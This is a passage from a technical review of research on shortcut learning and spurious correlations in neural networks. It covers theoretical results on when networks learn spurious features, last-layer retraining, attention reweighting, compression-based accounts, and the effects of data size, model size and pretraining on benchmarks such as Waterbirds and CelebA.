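The proof requires the minority share to shrink faster than $1/\log d$ as the dimension $d$ grows, so a fixed $p$ of 95%, or even 99.9%, does not satisfy it. If the minority share stayed constant, the spurious weight would overshoot the balance point and start to shrink, which could allow the causal weights to grow. The theorem covers only a limited number of steps, so it does not rule out the network learning XOR later.

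In simulations with 100 coordinates, the network does appear to learn XOR when the minority share is large enough. The spurious weight first rose and then fell, and several hidden units learned XOR around step 500. A wider network eventually reached perfect accuracy on both groups, though the spurious weight never disappeared. With a small minority share, margins on minority examples stayed strongly negative.

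For constant $p$, LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse a simplified model with one hidden unit. When the spurious weight has settled, the causal weight grows exponentially at the rate

$$R = 2p(1-p)\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If the causal weight starts at 0.01, it overtakes the spurious one after about $13/\eta$ steps at $p$ = 90%, $18/\eta$ at 95% and $59/\eta$ at 99%. The first part of the rate is the total pull that Qiu and colleagues derived. The logarithm appears because the unit's output weight has grown along with the spurious feature, and a larger output weight also speeds up causal learning. The rate therefore falls by a factor of 4.3 between $p$ = 90% and 99%, compared with 9.1 for $4p(1-p)$ alone. This speedup depends on one unit carrying both features, whereas in the simulations different units carried them.

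### Does the batch size decide the outcome?

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* argues that the outcome depends on how many examples each training step uses. It treats the training examples as players in a game with two strategies. A player updates the parameters either mainly through a causal part of the network or mainly through a shortcut part. Its payoff is the resulting drop in its own loss. The strategy with the higher average payoff gains players, and every player occasionally switches strategies by mistake.

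A player gains more when others push in the same direction, so the game has two equilibria, one with only causal players and one with only shortcut players. The causal equilibrium can have the higher payoff while the shortcut is the safer choice against a mixed population. When each step averages over all examples (full-batch training), the paper proves that the players reach the shortcut equilibrium in the long run. In mini-batch training, each step uses a small random batch, and several causal players sometimes end up in the same batch. Their payoff is higher there, so their strategy spreads and the players reach the causal equilibrium.

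This seems to contradict the XOR theorem, in which mini-batch training leads to the shortcut. But the two results rest on different assumptions.

| | LaBonte and Muthukumar | *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | logistic | squared |
| Separate causal and shortcut parts | appear in simulations | assumed from the start |
| Examples | always fresh | a fixed training set |
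| Batches | very large | the whole set, or small random batches |
| Training time | about $\log(d)/\eta$ steps | unlimited |
| Correlation strength | approaches 100% | absent from the theorems' conditions |

The XOR theorem requires batches much larger than the dimension $d$, and the simulations used 5,000 examples per batch for 100 coordinates. The average over such a batch is close to the average over all data, so this training resembles the full-batch case of the game, where both results favour the shortcut. The experiments by Qiu and colleagues are a better comparison for small batches, since they used 64 examples per batch. The network still learned the spurious parity first, which delayed the causal one, but it eventually learned the causal one too. That is compatible with a theorem about unlimited training time, so the results don't contradict each other.

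The game's prediction for mini-batches needs more support. The theorem assumes that a population of causal players earns more than a population of shortcut players, which is much of what needs explaining. Its conditions also do not include $p$, although the experiments with parities show that $p$ greatly affects the time a network needs.

The paper's experiment used Colored MNIST at $p$ = 90%. On test images with the same correlation as the training images, accuracy was 97.1% with full-batch training and 98.1% with batches of 128. A classifier that used only colour would score 90%. Even if all the errors fell on minority images, the full-batch network must have classified at least 71% of those images correctly, and the mini-batch network at least 81%. Both networks therefore relied on the digit to a large extent, and neither learned the pure shortcut solution. The paper's gradient projections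 do differ in the predicted direction, with images grouped by colour after full-batch training and by class after mini-batch training.

### Are high-loss examples minority examples?

If a network learns the spurious feature first, its early mistakes should be mostly minority examples. Several methods rely on this assumption to find the minority group without group labels. The best known, Just Train Twice, trains a network briefly, collects the training examples that the network misclassifies, and then trains a second network with more weight on those examples.

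Fazla and Hashemi give theoretical support for the assumption. They prove, for a very wide network and a simple data model, that if $\beta_s(2p-1) > \beta_c$, then early in training every majority example has an expected loss below $\log 2$ and every minority example has one above it. (A network that gives both classes equal probability has a loss of $\log 2$.) On Waterbirds, they found that a common-looking bird can get a higher difficulty score than an unusual one only because of its background.

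Qiu and colleagues tested the assumption by comparing the set $A$ of examples that a method selects with the true minority group $B$. They used the Jaccard score, which is 1 for a perfect match, and the containment score, which is the share of selected examples that really belong to the minority:

$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}, \qquad \text{containment} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|}.$$

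Just Train Twice and SPARE, a related method that clusters examples early in training, identified the minority group well when the spurious feature was much simpler than the causal one, as with parities. They did much worse on two harder datasets: staircases of degree 10 and 14 at $p$ = 90%, and a version of Dominoes at $p$ = 95% in which the causal part was a cat or a dog and the spurious part a truck or a car. On both, the highest Jaccard score stayed below 0.5 no matter when the first training stopped. Giving the selected examples more weight did not improve worst-group accuracy, which was 42% on the staircases and 53% on the harder Dominoes.

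Minority examples did tend to have higher losses, but that is not enough to identify them when they are rare. For example, 1,000 images at $p$ = 95% include 50 minority images and 950 majority images. If an early network misclassifies 60% of the minority and 10% of the majority, it makes 30 mistakes on the minority and 95 on the majority. The containment score is then 30/125 = 24% and the Jaccard score is 30/145 = 0.21, even though a minority image is six times as likely to be misclassified. Ranking the images by loss avoids the fixed cut-off between right and wrong answers, but it still requires choosing how many to select, and the size of the minority group is unknown without group labels.

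LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that the first network must train at least until the end of phase I, because its mistakes before then may have little to do with the spurious cue. If it trains too long on a fixed dataset, it can memorise the minority examples, as Puli and colleagues' linear model did, and the loss on those examples is then also close to zero.

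## Does a model that uses the spurious part still encode the causal part?

A network that misclassifies most gulls in forests may still encode the gull, since a network can encode a feature without using it. Its final linear layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the features from the layers below, so large weights on background features are enough to cause the errors. One can test whether the network encodes the gull by keeping the features and replacing the final layer's weights.

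### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues turned this test into a method, which they call Deep Feature Reweighting and others call last-layer retraining. On Waterbirds and CelebA they proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, by ERM on the usual skewed training set. The network started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.
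2. They discarded the final layer and froze the rest, so that each image $x$ gave 2,048 fixed features $e(x)$.
3. From held-out images, they kept the whole smallest group and an equally large random sample of every other group. In this balanced set the spurious part does not predict the label.
4. They fitted a new final layer to the balanced set by logistic regression, repeated this with ten random samples, and averaged the weights.

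With labels $y_i$ of −1 and +1, $m$ balanced images, and the constant term left out, the new weights are

$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i\,w^\top e(x_i)}\big) + \lambda\lVert w\rVert_1 .$$

The penalty on the absolute size of the weights sets many of them to zero, which helps because the Waterbirds refit uses only about 500 images for 2,048 features.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell by about four points on both datasets. Group DRO, a method by Sagawa and colleagues that trains the whole network to minimise loss on the worst group, reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA.

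The new layer recognises birds on either background, so the frozen features must already have contained information about the birds. The balanced images alone could not have supplied this information. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained all layers from scratch on those images, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA.

Refitting does not erase the background from the features. As *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) points out, the spurious attribute stays just as easy to decode, and only its contribution to the output changes. *NeuronTune* (2025) calculates this contribution for a linear model. If $p$ is the correlation strength in the data used for refitting, and $\eta_c^2$ and $\eta_s^2$ are the noise variances of the causal and spurious parts, the contribution is proportional to

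$$\frac{(2p-1)\,\eta_c^2}{\eta_c^2+\eta_s^2}.$$

With equal noise, this is 0.45 at $p$ = 95% and zero at $p$ = 50%.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found evidence that does not depend on refitting. They took an ERM network trained at $p$ = 95% and tested it on the same birds with the backgrounds replaced by plain grey. Its accuracy for the worse class was 93.7%, compared with 94.7% for a network trained on balanced data. On the original images, its accuracy for the worst group was 73.8%. The score for a full image was roughly the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, as in the hypothetical classifier $2b + 3g$ discussed earlier.

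Held-out images matter for the refit because the network memorises its training images. When Kirichenko and colleagues instead refitted the last layer on a balanced subset of the training set, worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA. The network had already fitted the minority images in that subset, so their features differed from those of new minority images. On CelebA, accuracy rose to 89.0% when all blond men were left out of ERM training and used only for the refit, so the network had learned to recognise hair colour during ERM training without seeing any blond men.

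### Does robust training produce better features?

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested whether robustness to spurious correlations requires a better representation, as many researchers had assumed. They refit the last layers of networks trained in different ways. On Waterbirds, refitting raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's went from 90.6% to 90.0%. On all six of their datasets, four of images and two of text, no robust method beat ERM by more than one or two points after refitting. The best group DRO networks gained almost nothing from a refit, which suggests that group DRO had mainly found better last-layer weights for similar features.

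Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, gave a similar result. On CelebA, ERM without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting and the highest after it.

Architecture and pretraining made a larger difference. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, and found that worst-group accuracy after refitting rose roughly in line with ordinary accuracy. A large ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds after pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet. It differed from the ResNet-50 in both architecture and pretraining data, so this figure does not separate the two effects.

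Later work has narrowed the conclusions of these two 2022 papers. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2023) applied the method to medical data and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, 2024) argue that networks sometimes discard key attributes towards the last layer. When they refitted a classifier on selected features from all layers, worst-group accuracy improved on several benchmarks. Earlier layers may therefore still encode the causal part even when refitting the last layer fails.

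Late in training, the features of all images in a class tend to converge on a single point, an effect called neural collapse. Its effect on bias is another open question, according to *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025). Some studies found it makes representations less biased, while others found it makes the groups harder to separate.

### Separate neurons or shared feature maps?

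Refitting the last layer is easy if the causal and spurious features are in different neurons, because the new layer can shrink the weights on the spurious neurons and keep the others. Qiu and colleagues found this separation in networks trained on parities and staircases. Some hidden neurons developed large weights on the spurious coordinates and kept them throughout training, while others gradually concentrated their weights on the causal coordinates. Refitting on balanced data reduced the last layer's mean weight on the spurious neurons to almost zero.

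| Task | Last layer | Causal units | Spurious units | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | before refitting | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.6 |
| Parity | after refitting | 0.57 | 0.01 | 57 |
| Staircase | before refitting | 1.38 | 0.77 | 1.8 |
| Staircase | after refitting | 0.17 | 0.01 | 17 |

LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same division in their XOR simulations and suggest that last-layer retraining works by giving more weight to the causal units.

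The evidence from photographs is weaker. Qiu and colleagues trained two new last layers on the same frozen features, one to predict the label and one to predict the spurious attribute, and counted the neurons with large weights in each. On Waterbirds there were 135 such neurons for the bird and 72 for the background, with 6 in both. On CelebA there were 149 for hair colour and 134 for gender, with 12 in both. Setting the shared neurons' weights to zero lowered accuracy at predicting the bird only slightly, from about 92% to 89%.

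But chance alone would produce a small overlap. Two random selections of 135 and 72 from the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 would share about 5, and selections as large as those for CelebA would share about 10. The count may also miss neurons that respond to both bird and background. Such a neuron predicts neither well, so it may get a small weight in both layers.

The division may also be less stable in image networks. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* tracked the last convolutional filters of a ResNet-18 on coloured digits. At a high learning rate, nearly all filters dominated by the digit's class early in training stayed that way, while many dominated by colour did not.

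Chew and Wang found mixed features in single feature maps. The last convolutional layer of their ResNet-18 produces 512 maps, each a small grid with one number per location. Global average pooling reduces each map to its average, and these 512 averages are the features the final layer receives. Chew and Wang trained the network on a ten-class version of Dominoes at $p$ = 95% and computed the Core Effect Percentage, the swap-based measure of reliance defined earlier, for whole maps and for single locations. Most whole maps scored around 50%, so they responded to both the digit and the object. Single locations mostly scored near 0% or 100%, so each responded mainly to one of the two. The same map therefore responded to the digit in one place and to the object in another, and pooling combined the two responses.

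Convolution may explain the difference from the parity networks. A convolutional filter applies the same weights everywhere in the image, so it can respond to an edge in the digit and a similar edge in a truck. In a parity network, each unit has a separate weight for every coordinate and can specialise in a few of them.

A linear layer can sometimes isolate the causal part even when the features mix it with the spurious part. Suppose one pooled feature equals $b + g$, where $b$ describes the bird and $g$ the background, and another equals $b - g$. Their sum is $2b$, so the background cancels. If the second feature were $2b + 2g$, no choice of weights could isolate the bird. With 512 features, many combinations could cancel the background, but the layer must learn one from a small balanced set. In Chew and Wang's experiment, refitting raised the output's Core Effect Percentage from 69.9% to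 81.6%, still below the 95.6% of a network trained with uninformative digits.

### Replacing the average with attention

To test whether pooling was responsible for this shortfall, Chew and Wang kept the convolutional layers frozen and replaced the pooling step. Their method, Deep Attention Reweighting, learns how much each location should count. If $A_j(u)$ is the value of map $j$ at location $u$, and there are $N$ locations, the two ways of computing feature $j$ are

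$$h_j = \sum_u \frac{1}{N}\,A_j(u) \quad\text{(average pooling)}, \qquad h_j = \sum_u a_j(u)\,A_j(u) \quad\text{(attention)}.$$

The weights $a_j(u)$ depend on the image, since a bird can be anywhere in a photograph. The attention module compares the activations at each location with a set of learned vectors, called queries, and gives more weight to locations that match. A first attention layer adapts the queries to the image, and a second uses them to collect the features. The module receives no information about position, so it can weight locations only by their content. Chew and Wang trained the module together with a new final layer on 1,000 balanced images.

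The output's Core Effect Percentage rose to 95.2%, almost the same as for the network trained with uninformative digits. Training the module to predict the digit instead lowered the percentage to 6.1%. The frozen maps therefore contained both parts in a form that attention could separate. Extra trainable parameters do not seem to explain the gain, because refitting the last convolutional layer along with the final layer involves more parameters than the attention module but reached only 85.7%.

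Chew and Wang then compared accuracy on minority images across six datasets. Besides the familiar three, they used Spawrious (dog breeds in generated scenes), SpuCo Animals (birds and dogs on different backgrounds) and UrbanCars (cars with two spurious cues, the background and a nearby object). The last column of the table shows the best result from three methods that use group labels during training: subsampling, reweighting and group DRO.

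| Dataset | ERM | Last-layer retraining | Deep Attention Reweighting | Best group-aware method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5% | 75.6% | 79.0% | 78.9% |
| Spawrious | 89.2% | 94.6% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 73.3% | 74.6% | 76.7% |
| SpuCo Animals | 39.8% | 63.2% | 67.1% | 65.4% |
| CelebA | 90.8% | 96.2% | 97.4% | 95.0% |
| UrbanCars | 73.0% | 87.1% | 89.7% | 82.2% |

Attention outperformed last-layer retraining by 1.2 to 4.0 points. On Waterbirds, group DRO outperformed attention by 2.1 points, and subsampling and reweighting were also slightly better than attention. These three methods train the whole network, so they can change the features that attention leaves fixed. The figures are not comparable with those of Kirichenko and colleagues, because Chew and Wang pooled the minority groups, balanced the classes, and started from random weights.

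On Dominoes, refitting left some reliance on the digit. Attention removed nearly all of it, but minority accuracy rose by only 3.4 points. Many of the remaining errors probably come from objects that the network cannot recognise, whichever digit appears with them.

### When refitting gives the wrong answer

A successful refit shows that the features contain usable information about the causal part, but not that ERM produced that information. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this on Dominoes. They trained a network only on the digits 0 and 1, froze it, and refitted its last layer on complete images to classify the half without the 0 or 1. Its accuracy was 92.5% when that half showed a 7 or a 9, although its original training had not required it to tell these digits apart, and 61.4% when that half showed a car or a truck.

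At $p$ = 100%, the ordinary ERM network did no better than this control on cars and trucks, so there is no sign that it had learned about vehicles. With 7s and 9s it reached 99% accuracy, which suggests it had learned something about them. At $p$ = 95% and 99%, ERM networks beat the control on all versions of the task.

In Kirichenko and colleagues' five-class version of the coloured-digits task, refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6% at $p$ = 95%, and from 0% to 77.3% at $p$ = 100%. Without a correlation, ERM reached 94.5%. The 77.3% may likewise partly reflect how easily digits can be read from features learned for another purpose.

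Refitting can also recover only some of the lost accuracy at lower correlation strengths if the causal part is hard to learn. On the harder Dominoes task of Qiu and colleagues, refitting raised accuracy on balanced data from about 69% to 78%, while a network trained without the correlation reached 85%. On their harder staircases, it recovered only 3 of the 10 points lost.

A small network may never encode the causal part. Qiu and colleagues prove, under idealised conditions, that a hidden unit with large enough spurious weights gets no gradient towards the causal coordinates. Such units keep encoding the spurious part, and a small network may have too few other units to encode the causal part.

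Attention cannot separate the causal and spurious parts by location when they overlap completely. On Colored MNIST, Chew and Wang found that attention did about as well as last-layer retraining. The overlap limits the pooling explanation more than the refitting test, since results on coloured digits show that a linear layer can often still recover the shape.

Texture and shape also overlap, and the last layer accounts for only part of a network's reliance on texture. A network trained on ImageNet followed shape in 21.4% of decisions on images where shape and texture conflict. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

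On Waterbirds, the main difficulty is pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layers of three kinds of network and measured worst-group accuracy.

| Network before refitting | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pretraining, then ERM | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet pretraining only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| ERM from random weights | 53.9% | 85.0% |

The pretrained network already encoded most of the information about birds, and ERM on Waterbirds added about four points. Izmailov and colleagues found an even smaller gain for a large ConvNeXt, from 94.0% to 94.3%. The ConvNeXt's pretraining data included many of the Waterbirds species as classes, and Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as a main test of feature learning. CelebA is better evidence that ERM learns the causal part despite a spurious correlation. A network trained on CelebA from random weights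 scored 39.8% before refitting and 85.0% after, well above the accuracy possible with ImageNet features alone.

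## How do the amount of data, the size of the model and pretraining change the split?

At a fixed correlation strength, a larger training set contains more minority images, and a classifier that uses only the background gets them wrong. Marty and colleagues treat training as data compression and calculate how many images it takes before the causal part becomes the better choice.

### The compression account

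Suppose a sender has to transmit the labels of $N$ images to a receiver who already has the images. The sender first transmits a model, and then only the information that the receiver needs to correct the model's predictions. A label to which the model gives probability $q$ costs $-\log_2 q$ bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident mistake costs a lot. The learner in this account chooses the model with the shortest expected message:

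$$\hat q_N = \arg\min_q \big[\,L(q) + N\cdot \text{KL}(q^*\Vert q)\,\big].$$

Here $L(q)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model. The second term is $N$ times the average number of extra bits the model needs per label, compared with a model that knows the true label probabilities $q^*$.

Suppose two models classify bird photographs with $p$ = 95%. The background model takes 200 bits to describe. It assigns 95% probability to the class that the background indicates, so encoding each label takes 0.286 bits on average. The bird model takes 2,000 bits to describe and predicts every label perfectly.

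| Training images | Background model | Bird model | Shorter message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 486 bits | 2,000 bits | background |
| 6,285 | 2,000 bits | 2,000 bits | equal |
| 20,000 | 5,928 bits | 2,000 bits | bird |

The switching point is the difference in the bits needed to describe the two models divided by the difference in their excess bits per label, here 1,800 / 0.286. At $p$ = 90% it is about 3,800 images, and at 99% about 22,300. Those training sets contain roughly 380 and 220 minority images, so the switch depends more on the number of minority images than on the size of the whole set. At $p$ = 100% the background model has no excess bits, so no amount of data leads to a switch.

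The cost of a real model is harder to determine. Marty and colleagues train networks on growing portions of a dataset in which only one feature predicts the label. They then add up how much worse each intermediate network $q_i$ predicts the next label than the final network $q_N$ does:

$$L(q_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\log q_N(y_i\mid x_i) - \log q_i(y_i\mid x_i)\big].$$

This measure is low for a feature that a network learns from few examples, so it is related to availability. The theory's inputs therefore come from the same networks whose behaviour it predicts. The experiments test whether learning curves for single features predict the outcome when the features compete.

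### Predicted and observed switching points

The test used the coloured digits with watermarks described earlier, in which the digit's shape is the causal part. The training data mixed several environments, each with its own set of random watermark patterns, so a network had to memorise the patterns before it could use them. One series of experiments tested colour as an alternative to shape that was simpler but less predictive, and the other tested the watermark, which was more complex but more predictive.

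Marty and colleagues trained networks from random weights on training sets of many sizes. They recorded the size at which the permutation importance of one feature overtook that of the other, and compared it with the size that the formula predicts. Across all configurations, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976, and the points lay close to the line of equality. Making colour noisier led networks to abandon it sooner. Enlarging the banks of watermarks delayed the switch from shape to watermark. (One figure caption has this last effect the wrong way round, but the formula and the main text agree.)

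The theory predicts a sudden switch because each candidate model uses only one feature. The networks switched gradually, using both features near the switching point. With a training set somewhat larger than the predicted size, a network therefore relies mostly on the causal part of the image but still partly on the spurious part. Marty and colleagues also note that real tasks have many partly predictive features, which may not separate neatly.

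### When more data makes a model less robust

In the watermark series, reliance on the digit's shape rose with the amount of data, peaked and then fell. Suppose a model that uses only the shape needs 0.1 bits more per label than one that also reads the watermarks, but takes 10,000 fewer bits to describe. Up to 100,000 images, the shape model gives the shorter total message. Beyond that, the model that also reads the watermarks does, and a network that learns them loses accuracy if their relation to the label later changes.

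Marty and colleagues conclude that a limited training set can act as a form of regularisation, because a complex spurious cue then takes more bits to encode than it saves. The effect requires a spurious cue that adds information to the causal part, as colour does in the original Colored MNIST. If the watermark adds no information, it saves no bits, however large the training set. Even where the effect exists, a practitioner would have to know roughly where the peak lies, and finding it in these experiments required separate training runs for each feature.

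The random-features model of Bombari and Mondelli gives another reason why more data can reduce reliance on the spurious part. Its implicit penalty, which allows the spurious part to substitute for the causal one, is

$$\tilde\lambda = \kappa\,\frac{2d}{n}$$

when there is no explicit penalty. Here $n$ is the number of examples, $d$ is the number of entries in each part, and $\kappa$ depends on the nonlinearity (about 0.1 for tanh). Doubling the data halves the penalty. The number of hidden units does not appear in the formula, which holds only when there are far more units than examples. In this model, then, widening an already very wide network changes almost nothing.

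### Why larger models can do worse on minority groups

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied how model size affects accuracy on minority groups. Most of their experiments used a reweighted loss rather than plain ERM, dividing each example's loss by its group's share of the data so that all groups count equally.

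The CelebA experiments trained a ten-layer ResNet at widths from 1 to 96. The Waterbirds experiments passed each image through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18, multiplied the resulting features by a random matrix, and trained only a linear classifier on the output. Model size for Waterbirds was the number of random projections, from 1 to 10,000.

| Worst-group accuracy | Best small model, reweighted | Large models, reweighted | ERM, all sizes |
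|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 74.4% | below 40% | below 50% |
| Waterbirds | 73.4% | 57.6% at best | about 56% |

Average accuracy improved with model size in every case. Under ERM, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size. Increasing model size therefore did harm only with reweighting, which helped small models but not large ones.

Large models lose the benefit of reweighting because how the examples are weighted matters little once a model can fit them all. With logistic loss and separable data, a linear model tends towards the same max-margin classifier whether or not the loss is reweighted. That classifier uses the combination of features that achieves a given margin with the smallest sum of squared model weights.

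Sagawa and colleagues studied memorisation in a toy model much like Puli and colleagues' linear example, with one causal number, one spurious number and many numbers of pure noise. Each example the model memorises through its noise adds to the sum of the squared weights, so training favours the feature that leaves fewer examples to memorise.

Suppose the causal number is +1 or −1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, so that it has the wrong sign in 16% of examples, and the spurious number has almost no noise. With 3,000 examples at $p$ = 95%, a model that uses the spurious number has to memorise about 150 minority examples, while a model that uses the causal number has to memorise about 480 examples from all groups. At $p$ = 80%, the model that uses the causal number has less to memorise, because there are now about 600 minority examples and its own count is still about 480.

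The theorem covers a more extreme case, where $p$ is at least 99.95%, there are at least 100 minority examples, the causal number is at least as noisy as in the example, and the spurious number is almost noiseless. In this case, worst-group accuracy is at most one third with enough noise numbers, while a reweighted model without any noise numbers can exceed three quarters.

In simulations with 3,000 examples and 100 numbers each for the causal and spurious parts, larger models did worse on the minority only if the majority was large enough and the spurious part was at least as clear as the causal part. The largest models did best when the groups were balanced or when noise replaced the spurious signal.

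These results do not show that large ERM models use the spurious part more than the training data justify. The rough count above switches at $p$ = 84%, as does the two-cue rule when the causal cue is right 84% of the time. In the theorem's setting, even the Bayes-optimal classifier for the training distribution would misclassify more than 99% of minority examples. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes the spurious feature is less noisy than the causal one, and that training might favor the spurious feature over an accurate but complex causal rule for other reasons.

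As a remedy, they discarded majority images at random until all groups were as small as the smallest, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training set. Worst-group accuracy for a large network rose to 84.9%, about ten points above the best small reweighted model, and larger models now did better than smaller ones. Removing nearly all the data helped because the discarded images had produced the correlation.

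### Model size under ERM

*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) tested plain ERM on a wider range of networks. They varied depth and width, trained each network until it fitted nearly all its training data, and compared pretrained networks with ones that started from random weights. Larger networks did not do worse on the worst group in any of these comparisons.

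On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than a pretrained ResNet with 18 layers, but size made little difference without pretraining. On CelebA, size made little difference with or without pretraining.

The Waterbirds result differs from the flat ERM result of Sagawa and colleagues because they increased the number of random projections of fixed features, whereas Pham and colleagues enlarged the pretrained network. Adding random projections gives a classifier more capacity to memorise but no better features for recognising the bird. When Pham and colleagues repeated that set-up, worst-group accuracy again stayed near 50% for wide models. Their larger pretrained networks had also learned more from ImageNet before training on Waterbirds, so the improvement may come from better pretraining rather than size itself.

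In the experiments by Hermann and colleagues and by Sreekumar and Boddeti described earlier, larger networks relied more on the spurious part in some cases and less in others. A larger network can learn a difficult causal part that a smaller one cannot, but it can also memorise more exceptions.

### Why pretraining might help

Under the compression account, pretraining may help because a pretrained network already contains information about what birds look like, so a bird model takes fewer additional bits to describe. If pretraining reduced the bird model in the invented example from 2,000 bits to 500 and left the background model at 200, the switching point would fall from 6,285 images to about 1,050.

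Marty and colleagues offer this rationale without testing it. The rationale also depends on what the pretraining data contain. If pretraining reduces the number of bits needed for backgrounds by as much as it does for birds, the switching point does not move. On Waterbirds the pretraining data favour the birds, since ImageNet contains many bird classes, and Kirichenko and colleagues' refits gave much better results with pretrained features than without.

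### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Researchers don't set the correlation strength in photographs of everyday objects, and they have compared networks that others had already trained. In 2022, Singla and colleagues tested 42 such networks on about 227,000 images from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using their noise-corruption measure, Relative Core Sensitivity. Higher values mean more reliance on the causal region. Convolutional networks averaged 0.41, while vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other, averaged 0.23.

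Zero-shot CLIP transformers scored lowest. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and "zero-shot" means that it picks the class name that best fits the image, without training on the labelled classes. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network, lowered the average for ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. Accuracy on unaltered images did not reliably predict accuracy when noise covered the object's surroundings. Two convolutional networks, EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4, differed by 0.4 points on unaltered images but by 9.2 points with the noise.

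Singla and colleagues suggest that transformers rely more on spurious features because their architecture builds in fewer assumptions about images. But transformers may score low because they still recognise the object under the noise, since the measure only partly corrects for resistance to noise. For example, suppose two networks use only the object and are both right 80% of the time when the noise is elsewhere. With noise on the object, the first is right 20% of the time and the second, which recognises objects well through noise, is right 60% of the time. Their scores are 0.60 and 0.33.

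### Images that show only the spurious part

*Spurious Features Everywhere* avoids noise by using real photographs that contain the spurious feature without the object, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. To find such features, the study multiplies the inputs of a network's last layer by their weights for class $k$, and looks for the directions in which that class's training images vary most. The class score is then a sum of contributions from these directions,

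$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}.$$

For "hummingbird", one direction responded to feeders, which are visible in about 15% of the training images. Two people confirmed 322 spurious directions in 233 of the 1,000 classes. Removing these directions' positive contributions made the network less responsive to the spurious images, so they accounted for part of its reliance on spurious parts of the image. The removal lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points.

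The resulting test set, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 images for each of 100 classes. For each class, the score is the chance that the model assigns that class a higher probability on a genuine image of it than on a spurious one. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The table gives the average score over the 100 classes for a convolutional network, ConvNeXt-L, and a vision transformer, ViT-B. Standard ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and the larger ImageNet-21k has about 21,000.

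| Network | Standard ImageNet only | ImageNet-21k, then standard | ImageNet-21k only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k clearly helped, and most of the gain remained after fine-tuning on the standard classes. This is probably because ImageNet-21k has separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so the network has to learn to tell a flag from a flagpole. Pretraining on other large collections, including hundreds of millions of captioned web images, gave no better scores, which suggests that the number of images matters less than whether training separates objects from the things that usually appear with them. Some classes, such as "flagpole" and "bookshop", remained strongly affected even after pretraining on ImageNet-21k.

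A network can score highly and still rely on the spurious part. If it gave every feeder a 60% probability of being a hummingbird and every real hummingbird 99%, it would score a perfect 1. The choice of images also affects comparisons between networks, because an image entered the set only if at least two of four convolutional classifiers mistook it for the class. The set therefore over-represents mistakes that convolutional networks make, which may partly explain why the transformer in the table scores higher when both networks train on standard ImageNet alone.

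### One architecture, three training methods

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, used three networks with the same architecture, ViT-B/16, which cuts an image into 196 patches called tokens. One network learned from labels in the usual way. The other two first trained without labels, one with DINO, in which the network learns to match the output of a second, "teacher" network, and the other with MAE, in which it learns to reconstruct hidden parts of the image.

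A transformer can process an image with a token missing, so there is no need to paint over the patch. If $\hat y$ is the probability of the correct class and $\hat y_{-k}$ the probability without token $k$, that token's influence is

$$z_k = \hat y - \hat y_{-k}.$$

Kang and colleagues compare influence outside and inside a box that people drew around the object. One index divides the average influence outside the box by the average inside, and the other divides the largest single influence outside by the largest inside. Values above 1 mean that the outside matters more. Both indices are averaged over the 26,317 images that all three networks classified correctly.

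| Index | Labels only | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average influence | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Largest influence | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |

DINO relied least on the surroundings by both indices. On the 12,458 images that at least one network misclassified, the three networks' values for the largest influence were closer together, at 0.94, 0.83 and 0.84. Kang and colleagues attribute DINO's lower values to its teacher, which they believe passes on mostly robust features, but they did not test this explanation.

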